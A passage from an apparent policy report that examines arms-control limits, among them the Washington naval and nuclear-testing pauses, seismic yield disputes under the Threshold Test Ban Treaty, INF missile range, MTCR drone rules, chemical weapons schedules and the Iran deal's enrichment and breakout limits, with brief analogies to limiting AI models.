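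The convention depends heavily on Turkey's judgement. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Turkey may close the Straits to warships if it considers itself in imminent danger of war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Turkey used a different article to bar both countries' navies, except for ships returning to their home ports. It also declared the Straits closed to outside navies, according to the Jamestown Foundation, although the article it had used restricts only countries at war. The convention is still in force after ninety years, although the parties could have asked to revise it after twenty.

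### "Permanent" and "substantial"

In May 1997, as NATO prepared to admit members in eastern Europe, it signed the Founding Act, a political agreement with Russia. NATO said that in the "current and foreseeable security environment" it would rely on its ability to reinforce its members rather than on "additional permanent stationing of substantial combat forces". Russia promised similar restraint in its own deployments in Europe. The two sides did not define "permanent" or "substantial".

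The vagueness mattered little until 2014. After Russia seized Crimea, NATO decided to send a battalion of roughly 1,000 soldiers to each of the three Baltic states and to Poland. The United States also began sending an armoured brigade of about 4,000 to eastern Europe, replacing it with another every nine months. NATO maintained that these forces complied because the units rotated and were fairly small. Russia replied that a brigade was always there, even though the soldiers changed.

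Russia's argument is persuasive if the aim was to limit how many troops NATO had near Russia's border. Under the League of Nations' measure of average daily effectives, a brigade of 4,000 that is replaced without a gap counts as 4,000, the same as one that never leaves. But a rotating force is easier to withdraw. A permanent garrison usually has housing, schools and families, while a government can end a rotation by not sending the next unit. Shakirov wanted Russia to ask for regular information on rotating forces, which would at least have settled how many there were.

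Some NATO members, especially Poland and the Baltic states, argued that the pledge no longer applied because Russia had destroyed the "security environment" the pledge described. Whether forces rotated became less important after 2022. Germany agreed to base a brigade of nearly 5,000 in Lithuania, formally set it up in 2025, and openly calls the deployment permanent. Germany plans to have it fully ready by the end of 2027.

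### Pauses

A pause limits when an activity may happen rather than how much of it is allowed. The people drafting one have to decide exactly which activity stops, and so would anyone who wanted to delay the use of new AI models.

The Washington naval treaty stopped the construction of new battleships for ten years from November 1921, with a few exceptions. Britain could build two, and France and Italy could start replacing old ships in 1927. Navies could continue to design battleships, rebuild the ones they had, and build cruisers, carriers and submarines. Much of the money went into cruisers. The London treaty of 1930 extended the pause to the end of 1936.

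A battleship takes years to build in a large open shipyard, so nobody could have hidden one for long. The pause held among the three largest navies. But Germany was outside the treaty, and in 1929 it started work on a small, fast armoured ship with 11-inch guns. France responded by starting a new battleship in 1932, and Italy started two in 1934. Both countries stayed within their treaty allowances.

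Japan left the treaty system, and the other powers did not renew the pause without it. Britain began two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could. In November Japan began the *Yamato*, which had 18-inch guns and was almost twice the size the 1922 treaty had allowed. The pause had saved the navies the cost of new battleships for about fifteen years. It had also let Britain's armour and heavy-gun factories shrink, which slowed rearmament.

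A pause in nuclear testing ended more abruptly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. They had no inspectors or binding agreement. France tested its first bomb in 1960. The three countries could still design and produce warheads and prepare test sites. American scientists also ran experiments with nuclear yields below the energy of a pound of TNT, which their government did not count as tests.

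At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume nuclear testing but would give notice first. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, with only a couple of days' warning. It carried out more than 50 explosions before the end of the year, including the largest ever, so it must have been preparing while the pause was in force. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks after the Soviet Union but did not begin a large series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

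The pauses in nuclear testing that followed the Cold War have lasted longer. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992. France paused in 1992, resumed in 1995 for a final series of six tests, and stopped for good in January 1996. It used the results to finish a warhead design and improve its computer simulations. By late 2025 the United States had gone 33 years without a nuclear explosion.

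Under these moratoria, governments could still build warheads of proven design, improve missiles, and study plutonium in experiments too small to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. That suited the countries that had tested most. The United States had data from more than 1,000 explosions when it stopped testing, while China had carried out only 45 when it stopped in 1996.

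## What happens when the limit is on performance that must be measured?

A limit on performance applies to what a weapon does in use, such as how much energy it releases or how far it flies. Inspectors can't check this by counting, as they can with tanks. The parties therefore need to agree on a test, the conditions for running it, and how to treat results close to the limit. START I's negotiators did this in great detail for throw-weight. Those who limited nuclear tests and missile ranges left more of these questions unsettled, and governments argued about the results for years.

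### A blank in the treaty

In 1974 American and Soviet negotiators took about three weeks to write a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. A participant recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that they had the whole text printed on treaty paper with a blank for the limit. The Soviet weapons and defence ministries wanted to be allowed one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on downwards. Nixon and Brezhnev settled on a limit of 150 kilotons for every test, more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (about 13 kilotons), and signed the treaty in Moscow in July.

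The treaty limited tests, which made it harder to prove that new large warheads worked, but a country could still build them. A modern warhead has a small nuclear first stage, the primary, which sets off a larger second stage. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) quotes an American defence official who said that testing the primary at low yield gave reasonable assurance that the design would work at full yield.

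Even the kiloton, the unit used to measure a bomb's yield, needed a definition. It originally meant the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, but there are three kinds of ton, and measurements of the energy in a gram of TNT mostly ranged from 900 to 1,100 calories. American scientists fixed the kiloton at 10^12 calories during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union used the same figure. But yield includes only the energy a bomb releases promptly, and *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, found no generally accepted definition of "prompt".

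### From tremor to kilotons

Neither country let the other's scientists near its tests, so each estimated yields from the seismic waves that reached its own instruments. A seismologist measures the size of a wave, corrects for distance, and takes the logarithm to get a magnitude, *m*. Explosions of known yield then give the constants *a* and *b* in the formula

m = a + b log Y

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The value of *b* is around 0.75 to 0.85, so an explosion ten times as large has a magnitude only about 0.8 higher. Small errors in magnitude therefore become large errors in yield.

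American seismologists knew the yields of their own tests and a few French ones, so they fitted the formula mainly to the Nevada test site. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and may be partly molten, and it absorbs much of the energy of a passing wave. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is on old, cold rock that transmits waves well. The same explosion therefore gives a stronger signal from Kazakhstan, by 0.3 to 0.4 units of magnitude according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Seismologists call this offset the bias. Anyone who ignores it overstates the yield by a factor of

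10^(bias ÷ b)

With a bias of 0.35 and *b* = 0.75, the factor is 10^0.47, or about 2.9.

Seismologists later learned the true yields at both sites and fitted a formula to each. National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives one pair:

- Nevada: m = 3.87 + 0.86 log Y
- Eastern Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.77 log Y

The second formula gives a 50-kiloton Soviet test a magnitude of 5.76. The Nevada formula converts that magnitude to 157 kilotons, so a test at a third of the 150-kiloton limit would have looked like a violation.

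In the 1980s seismologists had to find the bias without knowing any of the Soviet yields at the disputed site. One method compared two kinds of wave. P waves travel down through the Earth's mantle, including the hot rock under Nevada, while Rayleigh waves travel along the surface and largely avoid it. Evernden and Marsh used both to estimate the yields of 33 Soviet explosions. Without a correction, the P-wave estimates were three to four times as large as the Rayleigh-wave estimates.

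They also checked the bias against bomb design. Without a correction, the first three years of Soviet underground tests appeared to include none between 10 and 14 kilotons and a cluster around 100. That would have meant that Soviet designers either hardly tested primaries, which Evernden and Marsh put at 10 to 20 kilotons, or built enormous ones. With a correction above 0.35, the Soviet pattern looked much like the American one. This is weaker evidence than the seismic waves, because it assumes that both countries designed bombs the same way.

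### Was the Soviet Union cheating?

According to Evernden and Marsh, American studies had demonstrated the bias by the early 1970s. The government accepted in 1977 that it existed but chose a correction of only 0.2. They thought the right figure was 0.35 to 0.45, depending on the site. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2, and their formula for Nevada shows how much depended on the correction:

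| Correction subtracted from magnitude 6.2 | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|
| None | 630 |
| 0.2 | 355 |
| 0.35 | 230 |
| 0.45 | 175 |

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the treaty. Supporters of the charge pointed out that the largest tests in Kazakhstan had become bigger in the late 1970s. If the Soviet Union had been testing up to the limit before then, the bigger tests must have exceeded it. But the Soviet Union may have moved its largest tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic site.

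The Office of Technology Assessment disagreed with the charge. With a low correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates of yield above 150 kilotons. The same method put about as many American tests above the limit. The office also published calculations by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues, who used a correction of 0.35 and found that the six largest Kazakhstan tests averaged about 150 kilotons.

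Evernden and Marsh's formula gives 230 kilotons for a magnitude of 6.2 with the same correction, so seismologists who agreed on the bias could still get quite different yields. Even with Evernden and Marsh's preferred correction of 0.45, the five largest tests averaged about 175 kilotons. They suspected that a small error in the formula or an effect of the local rock explained the excess, and argued that the Soviet Union had nothing to gain technically by testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, also concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. The evidence did not justify the charge, though it could not show that every test was below the limit.

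### A cable in the next hole

The negotiators had foreseen part of this problem. A protocol to the 1974 treaty required each country to supply geological data and the yields of two explosions from each geologically distinct testing area, so the other could calibrate its formula. But this exchange would start only after ratification, and the US Senate withheld its consent partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. The protocol also gave neither side a way to check the other's reported yields.

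The Reagan administration wanted to measure each large test at the test site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into the second hole. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments on the surface record how fast the intact part gets shorter. A bigger explosion produces a faster shock wave. The engineers have to know exactly where the second hole runs, because an error of one metre in the distance between the holes changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit.

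American officials said CORRTEX was accurate to a factor of 1.3, meaning that in 95 cases out of 100 the true yield lies between the measured yield divided by 1.3 and the measured yield multiplied by 1.3. Officials usually put seismic estimates of Soviet tests at a factor of two. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismologists could also reach a factor of 1.3 if they calibrated the Soviet site with a few explosions of known yield. They could use CORRTEX to measure only those explosions, so foreign teams would not have to attend every large test.

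In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's experts measure one explosion at close range at its own test site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these joint experiments with making ratification possible. In June 1990 the two governments agreed on a new protocol. It provided for on-site inspection of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons and shock-wave measurement of those above 50, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, as van der Vink and Paine record, and it came into force in December, more than sixteen years after Nixon and Brezhnev had signed it.

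### How far can a missile fly?

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. It named the existing types that each side had to destroy. For any other missile, the parties needed a way to determine its range. The treaty text, reproduced by FAS, defines range differently for two kinds of missile.

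The range of a ballistic missile, which arcs through the sky and falls on its target, was defined as the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it. The range of a cruise missile, which flies on wings like a small aircraft, was defined as the greatest distance it could fly in its "standard design mode" before running out of fuel, measured along the Earth's surface.

A rival could follow ballistic missile tests by radar, so the first definition was fairly easy to check. But a government could escape the ban by flying a missile once to 5,600 km, even if it intended to fire it at targets 2,000 km away. The second definition was closer to the real danger, because it covered how far a cruise missile could fly, even if no one had flown it that far. It was also much harder to check. A 600 km flight proves that a missile can go that far, but a missile that flew only 480 km in a test might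 be able to as well. Tests of AI models have a similar weakness.

The treaty also had an exception for testing. It did not ban cruise missiles for ships and aircraft, which engineers often test on land. Such a missile did not count as ground-launched if it was launched at a test site from a fixed launcher that was used only for tests and looked different from a military one. A government could abuse this exception by testing a missile over a long distance from such a launcher, claiming that it was for ships, and then testing the same missile over a short distance from a truck. The missile would be illegal, but an observer would have to connect the two tests to know that.

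The treaty ended in a dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports the American finding that the missile was ground-launched and had a range between 500 and 5,500 km. Russia denied breaking the treaty and gave its first details about the missile in January 2019. According to AFP's *Russia says range of disputed missile is allowed under INF treaty* (2019), the head of Russian artillery, Mikhail Matveevsky, said its maximum range was 480 km and that exercises in 2017 had confirmed this.

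An exercise was poor evidence for that claim, because the treaty defined a missile's range as the distance it could fly on all its fuel. To support the claim, Russia would have had to let American experts check the fuel capacity and the engine's consumption, or watch a missile fly until its tanks were empty. The American finding also gave outsiders no measurement they could check. *Strategic Arms Control Beyond New START* (Evans, 2021), written at an American defence laboratory, nevertheless says that the treaty "clearly prohibited" the weapon. Both countries suspended the treaty on 2 February 2019, and it lapsed six months later, according to the Congressional Research Service.

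### 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

The Missile Technology Control Regime limits exports using two measures of performance together, range and payload. It is a voluntary arrangement that dates from 1987 and now has 35 member countries. Members apply a "strong presumption of denial" to exports of any complete rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km. Ford (2020), writing as a senior State Department official, explains in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that these figures define a nuclear-capable missile. Governments judge exports case by case if the system can fly 300 km but can't carry 500 kg, according to *Deemed Exports FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that licenses many of these exports.

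Range and payload depend on each other, because an aircraft that carries less cargo can usually carry more fuel. A hypothetical drone can lift 1,000 kg of fuel and cargo together and burns 1 kg of fuel per kilometre. Its maker advertises it as carrying 800 kg for 200 km, which is below the 300 km line. If the tanks are big enough, a buyer can load 500 kg of cargo and 500 kg of fuel and fly it 500 km. Officials have to consider every combination of cargo and fuel, because the rule is based on what the system is "capable of delivering".

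Large drones caused problems because they could easily exceed both figures without being nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* notes that the guidelines cover armed and unarmed drones. The Global Hawk, a reconnaissance aircraft, therefore fell into the same category as a ballistic missile. Piloted fighter jets can carry heavy bombs much further than 300 km, but the regime does not treat them as missiles.

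The United States first sought changes to the regime itself, then changed its own policy in July 2020. It began to treat some drones with a top speed below 800 km/h more leniently, including the Predator and the Reaper (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). Speed, a third measure of performance, helped to separate slow surveillance drones from fast cruise missiles. The Bureau of Industry and Security added the change to its licensing rules in January 2021 (*Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)*). The Biden administration later issued a classified memorandum that gave officials more flexibility over some drones and space rockets, according to Defense Daily's *Biden Memo Offers More Flexibility for Launch Vehicles, UAS*.

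On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports of certain drones as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft, without a presumption of denial. An American official told Reuters that the aim was to make the United States "the premier drone provider" instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. In January 2026, under an order on "American drone dominance", the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) let exporters use a standing exception to the usual licensing rules for some exports to close partners, provided they met notification and reporting requirements.

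*A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, calls the 2025 change modest and argues for more radical reform, on the grounds that supplying American missiles and drones to friendly countries would help counter today's threats. There is a good case for treating a reconnaissance drone like an aircraft. But the United States made these changes by reinterpreting the rules itself, and other members can do the same for their own exporters. When the old American limit on computer exports became outdated, officials at least had to publish a new number. The missile regime's figures of 300 km and 500 kg have not changed, although they now restrict American drone exports much less.

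### Room for error

A limit on performance needs a margin for two kinds of error. A weapon may perform differently from what its designers expected, and an observer may measure it wrongly. The Soviet Union raised the first problem during the 1974 negotiations. It and the United States later agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them. They did not define "slight" in kilotons. The United States added that it would review each breach to check whether it was part of a wider attempt to exceed the limit.

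This understanding did not cover measurement error. Suppose a country carries out 20 tests of exactly 150 kilotons, and its rival can measure them to a factor of 1.3. About half will appear to exceed the limit. Each test has roughly a 2.5% chance of measuring above 195 kilotons (1.3 times the limit), so there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the 20 will. A single high reading is therefore weak evidence of cheating. If the country instead tests at 195 kilotons, each test has a 50% chance of measuring above that figure, and there is a 97% chance that at least one of the first five will.

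These calculations assume random errors, which shrink when seismologists combine independent methods. Three methods that are each accurate to a factor of two are together accurate to a factor of about 1.5, since 2^(1/√3) ≈ 1.5. Calibration mattered so much because the bias between Nevada and Kazakhstan shifted every P-wave estimate in the same direction, so combining those estimates did not reduce it.

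The 1990 protocol left a wide margin below the 150-kiloton limit. A country could avoid both inspection and shock-wave measurement by declaring a planned yield of 35 kilotons or less. But if it then exceeded the limit, the explosion would be more than four times as large as declared, and even seismic estimates accurate only to a factor of two would probably reveal the violation.

The INF Treaty had no such margin. Russia's figure of 480 km was only 4% below the 500 km threshold. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range by its flight in "standard design mode" but did not specify altitude, speed or weather, and a tailwind could easily add another 20 km.

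## How are materials limited when they also have peaceful uses?

The missile regime had trouble with drones because the same aircraft can watch a border or carry a weapon. Many chemicals and nuclear materials also have both peaceful and military uses, and industry needs them in bulk. Ink makers use thiodiglycol, which is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for a bomb. Governments could not ban such materials outright, so they agreed to ban certain uses of chemicals. Nuclear inspectors look mainly at how much material a country has and how close that material is to weapons grade.

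### A ban on purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out its inspections. Article II, as published by OPCW, defines any toxic chemical, or any precursor used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is known as the general purpose criterion.

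A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that don't depend on toxicity; and law enforcement.

Prohibition is therefore the default, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains. A new poison invented for use in war is illegal from the first day, without any amendment to the treaty. Chlorine, which waterworks use to disinfect drinking water, is on none of the treaty's lists, but dropping it on people is a violation. In 2023 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped chlorine on Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

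The clause on types and quantities lets inspectors, who cannot see intentions, check whether the chemicals a laboratory holds fit its stated purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of the nerve agent sarin, but it would not need five tonnes. Someone still has to judge how much a purpose requires. Negotiators would need a similar observable sign of purpose to separate permitted from restricted AI research.

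Governments also dispute what the permitted purposes cover. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic-like gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed for years about whether "law enforcement" included the use of such chemicals. In 2021 the treaty's members voted to declare that spraying them as an aerosol was not a legitimate police use, but Russia and some others opposed the decision.

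### Lists and tonnages

Inspectors cannot visit every factory that handles poisonous chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore has three lists, called schedules, that determine what governments must declare and where routine inspections take place. OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024) stresses that the schedules do not define chemical weapons.

The Schedule 2 thresholds are in the treaty's verification annex, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces in its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The Schedule 3 declaration threshold comes from the UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025), and the threshold for unlisted chemicals comes from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty.

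| Chemicals | Example and peaceful use | Declare above (per year) | Open to inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin; almost none | 100 g in a research laboratory, any amount elsewhere | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol; inks | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene; plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
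| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

These thresholds are triggers, and they are higher for chemicals with more commercial use. If the threshold for phosgene were 1 kg, inspectors would have to deal with much of the plastics industry. The last row covers factories because of what they could make. Nerve agents generally contain phosphorus, many also contain fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur, so a plant that already works with these elements would be easier to convert to making weapons.

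Each country may also hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time, for research, medicine or protection, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A country must make most of this at one small plant, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. Inspectors can measure the vessels, and their small size makes it slow to produce a large stock. *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think* (Costanzi, 2023) reports that members had destroyed 72,304 tonnes of declared weapons by July 2023. If all 193 members held a full tonne, the total would be under 0.3% of that amount.

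The list also restricts some harmless activity. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, is in Schedule 1, and governments must normally give 30 days' notice before sending any Schedule 1 chemical abroad. Medical laboratories use tiny amounts of saxitoxin in tests, so the members added an exception that lets governments give notice as late as the time of transfer for 5 milligrams or less.

At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors check that the declared amounts are right, that nobody has diverted the chemicals, and that there are no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. These routine checks cover only the sites a government has declared, although the purpose-based ban applies to every building in a member country. For secret sites, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory at 12 hours' notice. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016)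 says that no country has ever requested one.

### Adding Novichoks to the list

Some entries in the schedules cover whole families of chemicals. The entry for sarin includes related molecules with up to ten carbon atoms in one part of the structure, so a chemist can't avoid it by adding a carbon atom or two. But no entry covered the Novichoks, nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret during the Cold War.

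Western governments had known about Novichoks for decades. Law in Action's *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals* reports that treaty members resisted listing them because they might have had to regulate the ingredients. That would have burdened industry and could have shown others how to make the agents. For years the United States classified Novichoks as top secret. Unlike a general ban, a public list has to name or describe what it covers, which can reveal sensitive information.

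In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. That summer Dawn Sturgess died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent (Costanzi and Koblentz 2020, *Updating the CWC*). The attack was already illegal under the general purpose criterion. But Novichoks were not yet listed in Schedule 1, so states did not have to declare stocks or facilities under it or keep within its one-tonne limit.

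The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed new entries for the treaty's schedules in October 2018. Russia objected at first, according to TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list*, then made a proposal of its own. The members adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The new entries covered two families of Novichoks, one other Novichok, and a family of nerve agents called carbamates. These were the first changes since the treaty began, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022).

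The new chemical listings took effect on 7 June 2020. The treaty set no deadline for governments to declare facilities that already worked with a newly listed chemical, so officials had to derive one from other rules. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set it at 2 October 2020, more than two and a half years after the Salisbury attack.

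In August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The poison appears to have been a Novichok from a branch with only one member named in the new entries, so it was probably not on the list either. Some chemists have recommended adding the whole branch. The general ban covered both poisonings without any amendment because it also applies to unlisted chemicals.

### Purpose without quantities

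The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses a purpose test, banning germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. But it has no list of controlled agents, no agreed quantities and no inspectorate.

Part of the reason is that bacteria multiply. A country that keeps a small vial can grow a large batch in days, so a ceiling on stocks would do little to limit how much it could soon have. Vaccine makers also use the same fermenters that a weapons programme would need. Politics mattered too. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol on declarations and visits, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence research and commercial secrets.

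The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but there was no inspectorate to investigate. Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

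Ricin and saxitoxin are toxins, so both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention cover them. The chemical convention limits a country to one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, including these two, and requires it to declare where it makes them. The biological convention lets a country hold whatever amount it considers justified for peaceful purposes.

### How much is enough for a bomb?

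The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants. It plans its work around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* gives the values, which allow for losses in manufacturing:

- 8 kg of plutonium
- 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which means uranium with at least 20% uranium-235
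- 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium

Uranium-235 is the kind of uranium atom that bombs and most reactors split. Almost all the rest of natural uranium is uranium-238.

A significant quantity is the size of loss that inspectors need to be able to notice, not a limit on how much a country may own. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of plutonium, over 5,000 significant quantities, and breaks no rule. The IAEA also sets itself deadlines for noticing a loss, based on how long it would take to convert the material into a weapon. The deadline is about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

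The 8 kg figure is arguably too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, but a lower figure would be harder to apply. A plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, which is already ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. Inspectors at such plants therefore also need cameras, seals and frequent checks.

### The 20% line

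Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Power stations usually need 3% to 5%, and bomb designers prefer about 90%. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, which pushes the slightly heavier uranium-238 outwards.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

work = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

*P*, *W* and *F* are the kilograms of product, waste and starting material, and *p*, *w* and *f* are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The table applies the formula to one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, assuming the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

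| Enrichment | Uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 | Work from natural uranium (units) | Share of the work to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 681 kg | 3,170 | 59% |
| 20% | 125 kg | 4,790 | 89% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 5,220 | 97% |
| 90% | 28 kg | 5,360 | 100% |

Enriching natural uranium to 20% uranium-235 takes almost nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Enrichment to 3.67% leaves 26 of them, and enrichment to 20% leaves four. Reaching 90% means removing nearly all of those four, far fewer than the 136 already removed.

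The line is set at 20% because a bomb made from less enriched uranium is usually considered too heavy to be practical. Many research reactors therefore use fuel enriched to 19.75%. But a country with a large stock just below the line is nearly as close to weapons-grade uranium as one with a stock just above it. In 2024, five American researchers argued in *Science* that even uranium just under 20% could fuel a usable weapon if someone had enough of it, and suggested a limit of about 10% to 12% for civilian fuel.

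### One year to a bomb

The agreement that Iran reached in July 2015 with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany started from a target for breakout time, which is the time Iran would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, not including the work of building the bomb itself. American negotiators wanted it to be at least a year, up from an estimated two or three months.

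Nobody can inspect a breakout time, so the negotiators turned it into limits on things that inspectors could count or measure.

| Limit | Level | Due to expire |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of Iran's oldest type | January 2026 |
| Enrichment | 3.67% | January 2031 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas, which contains 203 kg of uranium | January 2031 |

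Iran also agreed to remove the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons.

The formula shows how the limits fit together. Iran would need 5,360 units of work to make its first bomb's worth from natural uranium. The permitted stock already embodies about 940, leaving 4,420. If each old centrifuge does 0.9 units a year, a middling estimate, 5,060 of them do about 4,550, so Iran would need about eleven and a half months. Changing one limit at a time gives:

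| Change | Time to one bomb's worth |
|---|---|
| None | 11½ months |
| 19,000 centrifuges, about the number Iran had installed before the deal | 3 months |
| 840 kg of uranium at 3.67% in stock | Just under 4 months |
| 203 kg in stock, but enriched to 20% | About 3 weeks |

These idealised figures ignore breakdowns and the time it takes to rearrange the centrifuges, but they show why a limit on centrifuges alone would not have worked. Limiting the number of centrifuges also works only if they are similarly powerful. Iran was developing models several times as powerful, so the agreement restricted those separately.

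### What counted towards 300 kg?

The stock limit applied to uranium hexafluoride "or the equivalent" in other chemical forms. Much of Iran's enriched uranium was in reactor fuel, in liquid and solid waste, or stuck in the pipes of a plant that turned hexafluoride gas into powder. A commission of the countries in the agreement had to decide which of this material counted toward the limit.

In September 2016 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, reported that the commission had secretly exempted some waste and other material. The institute said that without such exemptions some Iranian facilities would not have met the terms by the day the deal took effect. The American government denied that anyone had loosened the limits. The commission's decisions were confidential at first, so outsiders could not tell who was right, but the governments published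 several that December. Early in 2017 the commission agreed that the uranium stuck in the pipes was unrecoverable. The IAEA's next count was 101.7 kg, half the limit.

Uranium that nobody can recover does not shorten the breakout time, so excluding it is consistent with the limit's purpose. But whether uranium is recoverable depends on how much money and effort someone will spend, and a government that wants a bomb may spend more than a fuel company would. Keeping the exemptions secret did more damage than the exemptions themselves, because it gave opponents of the deal good reason to suspect a hidden concession.

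### The limits end

Critics' other main objection was to the expiry dates. President Obama conceded in 2015 that the breakout time might shrink almost to zero after about thirteen years, as Iran brought in better centrifuges. Supporters replied that inspections would continue and that without a deal there would be no limits.

The limits failed long before they were due to expire. The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran exceeded the stock limit in July 2019, when the IAEA measured 205 kg of uranium, and exceeded the enrichment limit later that month. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the UN restored its sanctions that September. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) describes the 2015 agreement as defunct.

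Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. That amount contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA director general similarly estimated that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. The 5,060 old centrifuges allowed under the 2015 deal would need about five days to finish enriching enough for the first bomb.

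Nobody outside Iran can now say where this material is or how many centrifuges still work. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), the IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that its inspectors still could not verify this material or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of the uranium from peaceful use. The Iranian outlet Tabnak, in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), points out that this does not prove diversion.

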